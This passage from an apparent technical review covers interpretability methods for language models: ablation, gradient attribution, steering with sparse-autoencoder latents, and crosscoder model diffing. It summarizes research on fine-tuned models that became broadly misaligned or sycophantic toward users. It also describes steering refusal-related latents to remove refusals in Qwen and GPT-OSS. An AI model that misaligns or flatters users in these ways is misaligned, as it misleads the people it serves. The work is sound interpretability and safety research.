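The models have between 208 and 1,600 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about half a head on average in the smallest model and almost none in the largest. The actual overlap is close to this, so the best encoders are about as likely as other heads to be the ones that matter. The full rankings agree only slightly better. Across models, the correlation between probe accuracy and either of two measures of use was between 0.04 and 0.31.

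Part of the explanation may be that nearly every head encodes the horizon. The median head's probe was between 93 and 98 percent accurate, so little distinguishes the top ten from the rest. Pythia-12B is a partial exception, because its best encoders and most influential heads overlapped substantially when Gupta and Shenk used a more lenient threshold for influence. They also found that in most of the models, the feed-forward layers between the attention layers accounted for much of the causal effect, which a search limited to attention heads would have missed.

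In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) directly compared four language models on relations such as Paris being part of France, across five subject areas. Their decoding score measures how often they could identify the correct parent category from a model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, they subtracted the direction for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now rated Germany as more likely than France. This method swaps directions instead of only removing one, but it addresses the same question.

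| Model | Living things: decoded | Living things: swap worked | People: decoded | People: swap worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 88% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% | 92% | 46% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% | 85% | 25% |

For living things, decoding was more accurate in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, yet the swap succeeded less than a quarter as often. Ranking these models by linear decoding accuracy would therefore put their swap results in the wrong order. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real directions produced the intended change in 56 percent of cases, compared with 0.14 percent for random directions of the same size, so the successful swaps depended on the direction. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because Qwen3 14B may not use the information, or may use it along a direction that the method didn't find.

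### Attribution as an estimate of ablation

Ablating every latent separately takes a lot of compute. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, uses dictionaries of about two million latents, each of which would need its own run of the model. Attribution estimates the effects of all these ablations from the gradient, which shows how a small change in the activation would affect the output.

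Let L be the model's loss on a particular completion, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text. Let a be the activation at some token, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d a latent's decoder vector. This version of mean ablation changes the activation's extent along d from a · d to ā · d, a change of

(ā − a) · d

If g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation, a small step along d changes the loss by g · d per unit. Multiplying the two gives the estimated effect of the ablation:

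δ = (g · d)((ā − a) · d) = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

A positive δ means that removing the latent would make the completion less likely. A latent therefore scores high only if it is unusually active and the output is sensitive to it.

Here are two latents with invented numbers:

| | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Extent along d on this prompt | 1.5 | 9 |
| Average extent | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 8 |
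| Gradient g · d | −0.8 | 0 |
| Attribution δ | 0.4 | 0 |

According to the estimate, removing P raises the loss by 0.4, which cuts the completion's probability by about a third, while removing Q changes nothing. A ranking by activation would still put Q far ahead, because Q differs from its average by 16 times as much as P does. Q resembles the differences between networks that lie along directions with no effect on the readout's output.

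The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same all the way from a · d to ā · d, and it can be badly wrong when the gradient changes. Suppose the completion's probability follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(5 − x)), where x is the extent along d. At x = 9 the curve is nearly flat. The gradient of the loss is only −0.018, so the attribution for a reduction to x = 1 is 0.018 × 8 ≈ 0.14. But the probability actually falls from 98 percent to 2 percent, which increases the loss by 4. A gradient near zero can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use a latent or that it has more of the latent than it needs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the simple version, but they mention one remedy, integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path.

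Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, checked a similar estimate, gradient times activation, against actual ablations. They gave Gemma 2 9B reading-comprehension questions that it could answer correctly, and zeroed ten latents on each. The model still gave the exact answer to 92 percent of the questions when they removed the ten most active latents, but to only 51 percent when they removed the ten with the highest gradient times activation. Removing the ten lowest-scoring latents had almost no effect. So even within a single model, a latent's activity is a poor guide to its importance.

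### Ranking latents by activation or by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the two kinds of ranking on models that misbehaved. In an earlier study, OpenAI researchers had selected the latents whose activations changed most after harmful fine-tuning, then tested those. The latents that change most do not necessarily cause the behavior, so this selection could miss some that do.

The first case was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of completions from it, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They computed each latent's attribution for both answers and selected the 100 latents with the largest average difference. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a separate, well-behaved one. Only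 this second ranking compares two models, since the attribution ranking uses answers from the misaligned model alone.

They tested both lists by steering with each latent, subtracting its direction from the misaligned model's activations and adding it to the well-behaved model's. GPT-5 graded the resulting answers, and randomly chosen latents gave the range of effects to expect by chance. More latents from the attribution list than from the other list reduced or increased misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The second case, a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs in an undesirable way, gave the same result with 148 pairs of completions.

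The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Adding it increased misaligned answers by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than any other latent on either list. It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. If the same feature drives both behaviors, they share a cause that their descriptions don't suggest. But steering shows only that the latent can produce these behaviors, and strong steering towards inflammatory writing might worsen many kinds of answer.

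These results favor ranking the differences between two models by their estimated effect on the output, not by their size. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things unrelated to the behavior in question. However, attribution needs examples of the behavior, so it can only explain problems that researchers have already noticed. A list of activation differences can point them to problems they don't know about.

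### When other components compensate

The best-studied case of compensation after ablation is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's, and that removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

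Testing components one at a time underrates both the main heads, which the backups replace when they are removed, and the backups, which do little while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component in the intact model, including its gradient, so attribution can miss it too. They instead ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are absent. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

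Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. They argue that some components always counteract others, and an ablation merely removes what they were counteracting. Suppose one component adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and a second always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, so together they contribute 2. If researchers remove the first component, the second subtracts nothing, and the score falls by 2 instead of 3. This looks like partial repair, although the second component follows the same rule as before.

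To test this, they varied the strength of the key neurons' true-or-false signal in small steps. A backup's response should stay flat and then jump when it switches on, while the response of a component that always opposes the signal should change in a straight line. Of 81 downstream components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example also fit the pattern.

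*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both processes in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As they did so, the backup contribution grew, and the activity of heads that normally suppress copying fell almost to zero.

Under either account, a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that a component does little. Which account is correct affects how a reviewer should search. Constant opposition is present in a normal run, and Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict its strength from the model's weights, whereas a dormant backup becomes visible only after another component is removed. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task.

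### When the ablated state is unlike anything in training

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network in which abnormal activations lead to a false positive result. Its activations have four numbers, and one later unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all of the network's normal inputs. The researchers add the average difference between two classes to an activation from the second class. The network then assigns it to the first class, as expected, but in one case only because this normally silent unit becomes active.

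Zero ablation can mislead in a similar way in the same network. The third number is 1 for every normal input, so it carries no information about the class. But when we set it to zero for the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the silent unit rises to 1 and the score for the first class rises from 0.25 to 1.25, which makes the third number seem important for classification. Mean ablation leaves it at 1 and correctly shows no effect.

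To study such errors in real models, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed the activations out of their normal range. Many interventions then produced the expected answer through a hidden pathway. Measuring the distance between altered and normal activations did not reliably identify these cases, and on one of the two tasks the usual distance measures did worse than guessing.

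In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual downstream neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30 percent on one task, but only for interventions that an optimizer found after the researchers excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. The problem therefore seems uncommon for simple interventions and more serious for optimized ones. Liu and Chen tested interventions that insert information, so the rates for ablation may differ.

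### When a feature is spread over several latents

Ablating one latent removes a whole feature only if the dictionary represents that feature with a single latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which a dictionary may divide into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the model relies on the general category, removing the comma latent will affect only text with commas, and the feature will look less important than it is.

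The pieces are often harder to recognize than this. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for GPT-2 small that spread a yes-or-no property, the position of a name, over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a related failure in which several latents share nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts, such as one for color in one grammatical role and another for color in a different one.

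A general latent can also fail to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. Shi and colleagues recount an example from a spelling task in which the latent for the word "short" also encoded the word's first letter. Removing that latent reduced the correct letter's logit lead by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who ablated only the general latent for words starting with S would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of "short".

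If the pieces share a direction, projecting out that direction removes them all at once. If they don't, researchers have to find the related latents and ablate them as a group. This matters especially for model-exclusive latents, because a crosscoder may classify one piece of a feature as exclusive and the rest as shared. Removing only the exclusive piece would then change little, even if the model depends heavily on the whole feature.

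## Steering a feature to see what it can change

To steer a model with a latent, researchers add the latent's direction to the model's activations and see how the output changes. This works on any prompt, whereas ablating a latent has an effect only on prompts where the latent is active. Most of the causal evidence about latents exclusive to Qwen, Llama or GPT-OSS comes from steering.

### The steering formula

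Jiralerspong and Bricken replace the activation x at every token with

x′ = x + α s_max d

Here d is the latent's decoder vector, s_max is the highest value the latent reached on the training data, and α is the steering strength. At α = 1, steering adds as much of the latent as was present in its strongest training example. A negative α subtracts a multiple of d.

Scaling by s_max makes the same strength α comparable across latents. If one latent peaks at 3 and another at 30, α = 1 adds 3d for the first and 30d for the second. Without the scaling, adding 10d would be more than three times the first latent's natural maximum but only a third of the second's. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the maximum was typically about 15.

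Even steering at α = 1 does not reproduce a natural state, because it adds the latent's maximum value at every token, while a latent normally peaks on only a few. Steering also adds to the latent's existing value, so a latent with a maximum of 15 that is already at 12 goes to 27.

### Producing a behavior and relying on a feature

Researchers use steering to support three different claims: that a direction can produce a behavior, that the model normally uses the direction to produce it, and that the direction explains why two models behave differently. Amplifying a latent's direction supports only the first claim.

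Imagine a model that refuses a request whenever an internal score exceeds 5. Two features, U and V, each add one point to the score per unit. On harmful requests U is 6 and V is 0, and on harmless requests both are 0. If researchers add 10 units of V, the model refuses a harmless request for a recipe, so V can produce refusals. But V doesn't contribute to the model's normal refusals, and a second model that has U but lacks V would refuse the same requests.

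Subtracting V can mislead too. Subtracting 10 units of V on a harmful request lowers the score from 6 to −4, so the model complies. This suggests that the model relied on V, even though V was 0 before the subtraction. Ablation would correctly show that the model didn't rely on V, because it removes only what is present.

The difference between ablation and negative steering can be large. For a latent with a maximum of 15, this is how much of it remains on three tokens:

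| Latent's normal value | After ablation | Steering at α = −0.5 | Steering at α = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7.5 | −22.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −4.5 | −19.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 4.5 | −10.5 |

Latent values are never negative, so the dictionary would never assign most of the steered values. The reversed direction may also represent something in the model. In the smallest case of superposition, two features point in opposite directions, so subtracting one is the same as adding the other.

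### The tests on Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each of their main latents on 30 prompts. For Qwen's party-alignment latent, they used neutrally worded questions on sensitive subjects, such as the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and varied α from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.5. For Llama's American exceptionalism latent, they used prompts about the United States and varied α from −10 to 10. They always took the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a change in the answers.

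Claude Opus 4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the political attitude in question and, separately, for coherence. Tracking coherence matters because strong steering can make a model just repeat a few words. In the earlier transfer test, the judge had instructions to ignore such breakdowns.

Amplifying the party-alignment latent moved Qwen's answers towards the Chinese government's positions, and suppressing it moved them away, while the answers stayed coherent. The unsteered model declined to answer a question about June 4, 1989. With the latent suppressed at α = −1.5, the model described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. With it amplified at α = 2, the model defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. The unsteered answer on Hong Kong followed the official line, but at α = −0.5 the model mentioned prosecutions of journalists and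 restrictions on who could stand for election. Suppression barely changed its answer to a question about Taiwan's status.

The rating scale combines refusal and propaganda in one score. An answer that openly discusses the subject scores 1, a smooth refusal scores 3, and obvious propaganda scores 5. A drop from 3 to 1 means the model stopped refusing, while a rise from 3 to 5 means it started producing propaganda. The average over 30 prompts doesn't separate these changes, so finding out which behavior changed requires reading the individual answers.

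The researchers also tried each latent in the other model. Steering with the party-alignment latent had almost no effect on Llama, and the American exceptionalism latent left Qwen at its default score of 20 percent (1 out of 5). These results support the claim that the directions are specific to one model. However, as in the transfer test, each direction has to be translated for the other model, and a poor translation would also have no effect.

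Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the latents on questions about other countries to check that they did not stand for propaganda or national pride in general. Qwen began to write about the Communist Party, and Llama about American exceptionalism, so each latent's content is specific to one country. But neither model normally brings up these subjects when asked about other countries, so this result too shows what the directions can produce, not how the models use them.

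The test of GPT-OSS-20B's copyright latent used 30 requests for well-known texts, such as the opening of a Harry Potter novel, and 30 harmless questions. When suppressing the latent stopped the refusals, the model's answers became much less coherent, and it mostly invented the text it was supposed to quote. This is weaker evidence than the result for Qwen, because suppression may have stopped the refusals by damaging the model's general ability to write coherently.

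### Why suppression changed Qwen but not Llama

Anthropic reports that suppressing Llama's American exceptionalism latent had no notable effect, but amplifying it changed the model's output. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, unsteered Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. At α = 0.5, half the natural maximum, it named the United States as a leader in the economy, military power, innovation, human rights and culture. A change at this strength shows that Llama's later layers respond to this direction.

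But the unsteered answer contained no American exceptionalism for suppression to remove. Llama may not use the latent, or may use it only for prompts unlike these. A better test would ablate the latent on prompts where unsteered Llama ranks the United States above other countries, and check whether the ranking changes. The experiments show that Llama has a direction that can produce such claims, but not that Llama normally uses it or that it explains any difference between Llama's and Qwen's ordinary answers.

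Qwen did have a behavior to remove, since it normally refused or gave the official line. Suppressing the latent produced coherent and more open answers, in some cases at α = −0.5. Of the two latents, therefore, only Qwen's shows signs that the model relies on it. This evidence is indirect because even α = −0.5 subtracts half the natural maximum at every token, including those where the latent is inactive. As with feature V, the reversed direction might have blocked refusals that the latent did not cause. Ablating the latent on the same 30 prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

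Jiralerspong and Bricken found a party-alignment latent with similar effects in the DeepSeek model. That model builds on Qwen3-8B, so the result is not a fully independent replication.

Qwen's narrower political latents resemble Llama's. On the prompt "What's on your mind?", amplifying the Hong Kong latent at strengths of 1.5 to 3 made Qwen generate a declaration of loyalty to the country. Amplifying the Taiwan latent at the same strengths made it generate a claim to be the only legitimate government of China. Suppressing these latents had no interpretable effect, probably because the prompt is unrelated to Hong Kong or Taiwan and the latents were already inactive.

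Other latents also looked meaningful, but as with the Falun Gong latent, steering them had no consistent effect. They included a Qwen latent for the origins of COVID-19 and two Llama latents, one for Native American history and one for rhetoric that casts the media, Democrats and technology companies as enemies of conservative values. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that such latents are finer aspects of broader features, or merely correlate with them, and have no strong effect of their own.

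### Input features and output features

Automatic descriptions summarize the texts on which a latent is active, so they may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. The description of Qwen's party-alignment latent mentions human rights, political dissent and the persecution of activists. Amplifying this latent made Qwen defend the government, though a reader of the description might expect it to write more about persecution. Similarly, amplifying the latent for concerns about China's "debt trap diplomacy" made Qwen praise the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad.

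*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates latents that mainly detect something in the input from latents that mainly promote certain words in the output. The first step is to multiply a latent's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. This technique, the logit lens, lists the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most favors.

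The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. The output score comes from an experiment. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

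P = (1 − r/|V|) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. If steering raises a listed token's probability from near zero to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.8.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

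Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found few with both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both, which matters for model diffing because most crosscoders compare middle layers. A middle-layer latent may still influence the output through later computation that a list of favored tokens doesn't capture.

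They then tested whether the output score helps in choosing latents for steering. They used AxBench, a benchmark that combines ratings of whether the text contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the user's instruction. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows (higher is better):

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
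| SAE latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selecting latents raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with the researchers' own rerun. The paper reports a two- to threefold gain because it compares against AxBench's published scores. A plain prompt still worked about twice as well as the selected latents.

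Selecting latents by output score finds ones that can produce a behavior. A latent can score high even if it is almost never active in ordinary use, so a high score is not evidence that the model relies on it.

### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model, given a latent's description, could predict which texts would activate the latent. They measured steering with AxBench's ratings on 100 latents from each SAE.

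The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.298. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was stronger (0.54) for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. For those with about 520, it was slightly negative, though not significantly so.

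Wang and colleagues also proposed choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. This method raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of 2, compared with 0.23–0.29 for selection by output score.

More interpretable SAEs did not gain more from this selection (τ = −0.07). The researchers take this as further evidence that more interpretable SAEs aren't necessarily more useful. But they measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's original score, so an SAE that steered badly at first could gain a lot and still end up no better than the others. The selected latents of more interpretable SAEs could therefore still steer better.

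The study compares whole dictionaries rather than single latents, but it still suggests that a clear description is weak evidence that a latent can change behavior. Claude selected the candidates in the Llama–Qwen comparison by their descriptions, so it may have missed latents that have large effects but dull descriptions.

### Effects that vary with the context

A steering experiment adds the same direction on every prompt, but the later layers may turn it into a different change in the output each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for latents in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They removed each latent on up to 64 prompts where it was active, recorded how every output logit changed, and compared the changes across prompts.

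One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between the logit changes on different prompts. If removing a latent lowers only the logit for "France" on two prompts, the similarity is 1. If it lowers only "apple" on one prompt and only "car" on the other, the similarity is 0, even if the latent has the same function on both, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

Consistent effects were very rare. Among latents tied to facts about which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data for analysis, and only 25 of these pushed the logits in one shared direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the type of SAE, had effects confined to a few dimensions. Among 239 latents tied to operations such as copying and applying a rule, only 3 pushed the logits in one shared direction. More than half of the latents in both groups fitted none of the categories, so the proportions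 depend on how the researchers set the category boundaries.

The latents without a consistent direction could still be important. In one task, the model had to find a trigger word in a list and give the label the prompt had assigned to it. Removing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. Steering with a fixed direction could easily miss such latents, because they don't correspond to any single change in the output. The latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 may therefore do more than their steering results suggest.

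Hoang and colleagues studied removing a direction, not amplifying it, and only at one layer of one small model. But an added direction passes through the same later layers, so its effects should also vary across prompts. An average over 30 prompts can hide this variation. A latent that changes ten answers a lot and the other twenty not at all can have the same average effect as one that changes all thirty slightly.

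### Crowded neighborhoods

How strongly researchers must steer a latent also depends on the other latents in the dictionary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which a latent raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with how crowded the latent's neighborhood is, measured as the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the 50 nearest decoder vectors.

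Latents in more crowded neighborhoods tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the steering strength needed was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 in the same layer of the 2B model, and weaker still in Llama 3.1 8B. It disappeared near the end of the 2B model. In Qwen3-8B, however, the latents that never reached the threshold tended to have more crowded neighborhoods, and crowding made no difference among the rest. Where the correlation held, crowding helped to rank the latents but not to predict the strength each one needed.

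A likely explanation is that steering also moves the activation along neighboring directions. If two decoder vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding α times one vector moves the activation αc along the other. For example, if a latent has an average similarity of 0.2 with 50 neighbors, steering it with α = 5 moves the activation by an average of 1 along each neighbor's direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbors of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer latents.

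If so, part of a latent's steering effect may come from its neighbors. This complicates claims about exclusive latents, because the neighbors of a Qwen-exclusive latent may include latents that Qwen shares with Llama. Amplifying the exclusive latent would then also amplify shared features, which could cause the change in behavior. Steering with the nearest shared latents separately would show how much they contribute.

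### Controls for a steering claim

Steering, like ablation, needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 to any given feature, so its effects show how the model responds to general disturbance. Randomly chosen latents are a stricter comparison because the dictionary learned their directions from the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used them in their study of misaligned models. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared strengths and models in the 30-prompt tests, but not directions. A comparison with other directions matters most for the copyright latent, where suppression also damaged coherence.

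The comparison is fair only if the pushes are equally strong, and using the same α doesn't guarantee this. At α = 1, a latent with a maximum of 30 adds a vector ten times as long as one with a maximum of 3. Papers also define strength differently; Arad and colleagues scale it to the most active latent on the prompt rather than to the steered latent's own maximum. The size of the activations also matters. Khan and colleagues used the same range of strengths in layers 22 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B, but their scaling made the push about 2.5 times as strong in layer 24, where the model's output broke down.

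Effects at natural strengths are better evidence about ordinary behavior than effects at extreme ones. Steering Llama's American exceptionalism latent worked at half its maximum activation, whereas the examples for Qwen's Hong Kong, Taiwan and lending latents used 1.5 to 3 times theirs. The natural limit of suppression is ablation, which removes the latent's activation entirely. Researchers who report strong negative steering should therefore also report ablation on the same prompts.

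Unrelated prompts show whether steering has a specific effect. In the copyright test, amplifying the latent made GPT-OSS-20B refuse some of the 30 harmless questions on copyright grounds, so the direction encodes a reason for refusing as well as a tendency to refuse. Suppression needs the same check, because a direction that stops refusals by damaging the model should also worsen its answers about photosynthesis or the capital of France. Khan and colleagues left such side effects for later work, so it is still unknown whether latents in crowded neighborhoods, which are easiest to steer, also disturb unrelated behavior the most.

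## Moving the difference from one model into the other

Steering shows what a direction can do inside one model, but not how much of the difference between two models it explains. To measure that, researchers use a dictionary to find a difference, transplant it from one model into the other, and check how much closer the two models' outputs become.

### The transplant test

Dumas and colleagues and Minder and colleagues ran this test on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It has five steps:

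1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the chosen layer.
2. Use the dictionary to estimate the difference between them. For a crosscoder, the estimate is the chat reconstruction minus the base reconstruction. A diff-SAE produces it directly.
3. Add the estimate to h_base.
4. Put the result in place of h_chat and run the chat model's remaining layers.
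5. Compute the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones.

The baseline follows the same steps but adds nothing to h_base. The recovered share of the gap is

1 − KL(with the estimate added) / KL(baseline)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the baseline KL divergence is 0.50 and adding the estimate lowers it to 0.20. The recovered share is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 60 percent. Lowering the divergence to 0.06 would give a share of 88 percent, and raising it to 0.60 would give −20 percent.

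To test only some of the chat-exclusive latents, researchers add just their contributions, the sum of fⱼ d_chat,j over the chosen latents.

The baseline already uses the chat model's later layers, so the test measures only the part of the gap that passes through the chosen layer. Suppose the base model's output diverges by 0.80 from the chat model's, and running the base activations through the chat model's later layers reduces this to 0.50. The later layers account for this 0.30 reduction, which the recovered share leaves out. The test also assumes that those layers can use base activations, which is plausible only for closely related models.

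Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the responses. Their results therefore describe next-token predictions within the chat model's own answers, not what a patched model would write by itself.

### Crosscoders and diff-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B

Dumas and colleagues compared the two kinds of dictionary and an ordinary SAE trained only on the chat model. They transplanted each one's full estimate of the difference between the models and, separately, its error, the part of the difference that the estimate misses. They also transplanted just the chat-specific latents, those with latent-scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6.

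| Dictionary | Full estimate | Error | Chat-specific latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | about 10–20% |
| Chat-model SAE | not reported | not reported | about 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | about 40–60% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | not reported | 37% (below 0.3), 55% (below 0.6) |

The crosscoder's reconstruction error closed as much of the gap between the models as its reconstruction did, so a reviewer who read every latent would still miss information with a large effect on the output.

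The diff-SAE did much better. One likely reason is that it needs few of its active latents to represent what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports a similar advantage in tests on ten models with implanted behaviors. Three crosscoders without its difference term succeeded on only six, five and four of those models.

The diff-SAE has more chat-specific latents, which could explain its lead in the last column. To test this, Dumas and colleagues trained a version with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activations, and it kept most of the lead. This control limits the size of the dictionary but doesn't equalize the number of chat-specific latents across methods.

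### Why the shares do not add up to 100 percent

The crosscoder's two shares add up to 120 percent and the diff-SAE's to 118 percent, even though the estimate and the error together make up exactly the true difference. The shares don't have to add up to 100 percent because they come from separate experiments, and KL divergence doesn't shrink in proportion to the difference that remains. For small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in logits.

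Suppose the baseline leaves one logit 2 units too low, with a KL divergence of 0.40. Adding the estimate raises the logit by 1 unit. This halves the difference and cuts the divergence to a quarter, or 0.10, so the recovered share is 75 percent. Adding the error instead also raises the logit by 1 unit and recovers 75 percent. The shares add up to 150 percent, although each part supplied half of the difference. They could also add up to less than 100 percent, for example if the later layers responded only when both parts were present.

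A recovery of 60 percent therefore doesn't mean the crosscoder found 60 percent of the difference between the models. These percentages are most useful for comparing methods on the same models and text.

### Explained variance and recovered behavior

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by the share of variance it explains, which measures how closely it reconstructs the activations. This measure gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, whether or not those directions affect later layers. If 90 percent of the variance in a difference lay along directions with no effect on later layers, a dictionary could explain that 90 percent and recover none of the behavior, all of which would depend on the remaining 10 percent.

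The diff-SAE explained 82 percent of the variance, compared with 91 percent for the chat-model SAE, yet its chat-specific latents recovered more of the gap. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behavior, and that the diff-SAE leaves this noise out. That would fit the networks of Braun and colleagues, whose hidden layers can differ without any change in output. But the two percentages are shares of different quantities, because the chat-model SAE reconstructs whole activations, which consist largely of what both models share. Some of what the diff-SAE missed also affects behavior, since transplanting the missed part closed 30 percent of the gap.

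The most interpretable part of the difference between two models' activations may have little effect on behavior. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a task about months on which a base model was right 36.3 percent of the time and its fine-tuned version did much better. The researchers copied parts of the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, then ran the base model's later layers on the result. Copying the coordinates in a Fourier plane, where a repeating sequence such as the months forms a circle, raised accuracy only to 37.3 percent. Copying the components along a small set of directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0 percent. With 16 of these directions, the base model reached 91 to 94 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance.

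### Where in a conversation the difference lies

An average over whole responses hides large differences between tokens. Minder and colleagues found that the average KL divergence over nine early tokens was more than three times the average over the full response. Their crosscoders recovered 78 percent of the gap on these early tokens and 59 percent overall. The reconstruction error did slightly better than the reconstruction over full responses but more than twice as badly on the early tokens. The crosscoders' latents therefore explain the start of the chat model's answers better than the rest.

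Chat models mark the boundaries between turns with template tokens, and 40 percent of the exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly at these tokens. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's complete activations at template tokens only. This worked as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents at every token, or slightly better.

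The transplant test also showed which rankings of latents relate to behavior. From each crosscoder, the researchers took the 3,176 latents that looked most exclusive by decoder length and split them into a top and a bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half recovered 50 percent of the early gap and the bottom half 6 percent. With the L1 penalty, the top half recovered about as much as the bottom half or less, as expected if many of those latents were artifacts. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling identified the ones that recovered more of the gap, and on the early tokens they did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

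### Replacing whole layers

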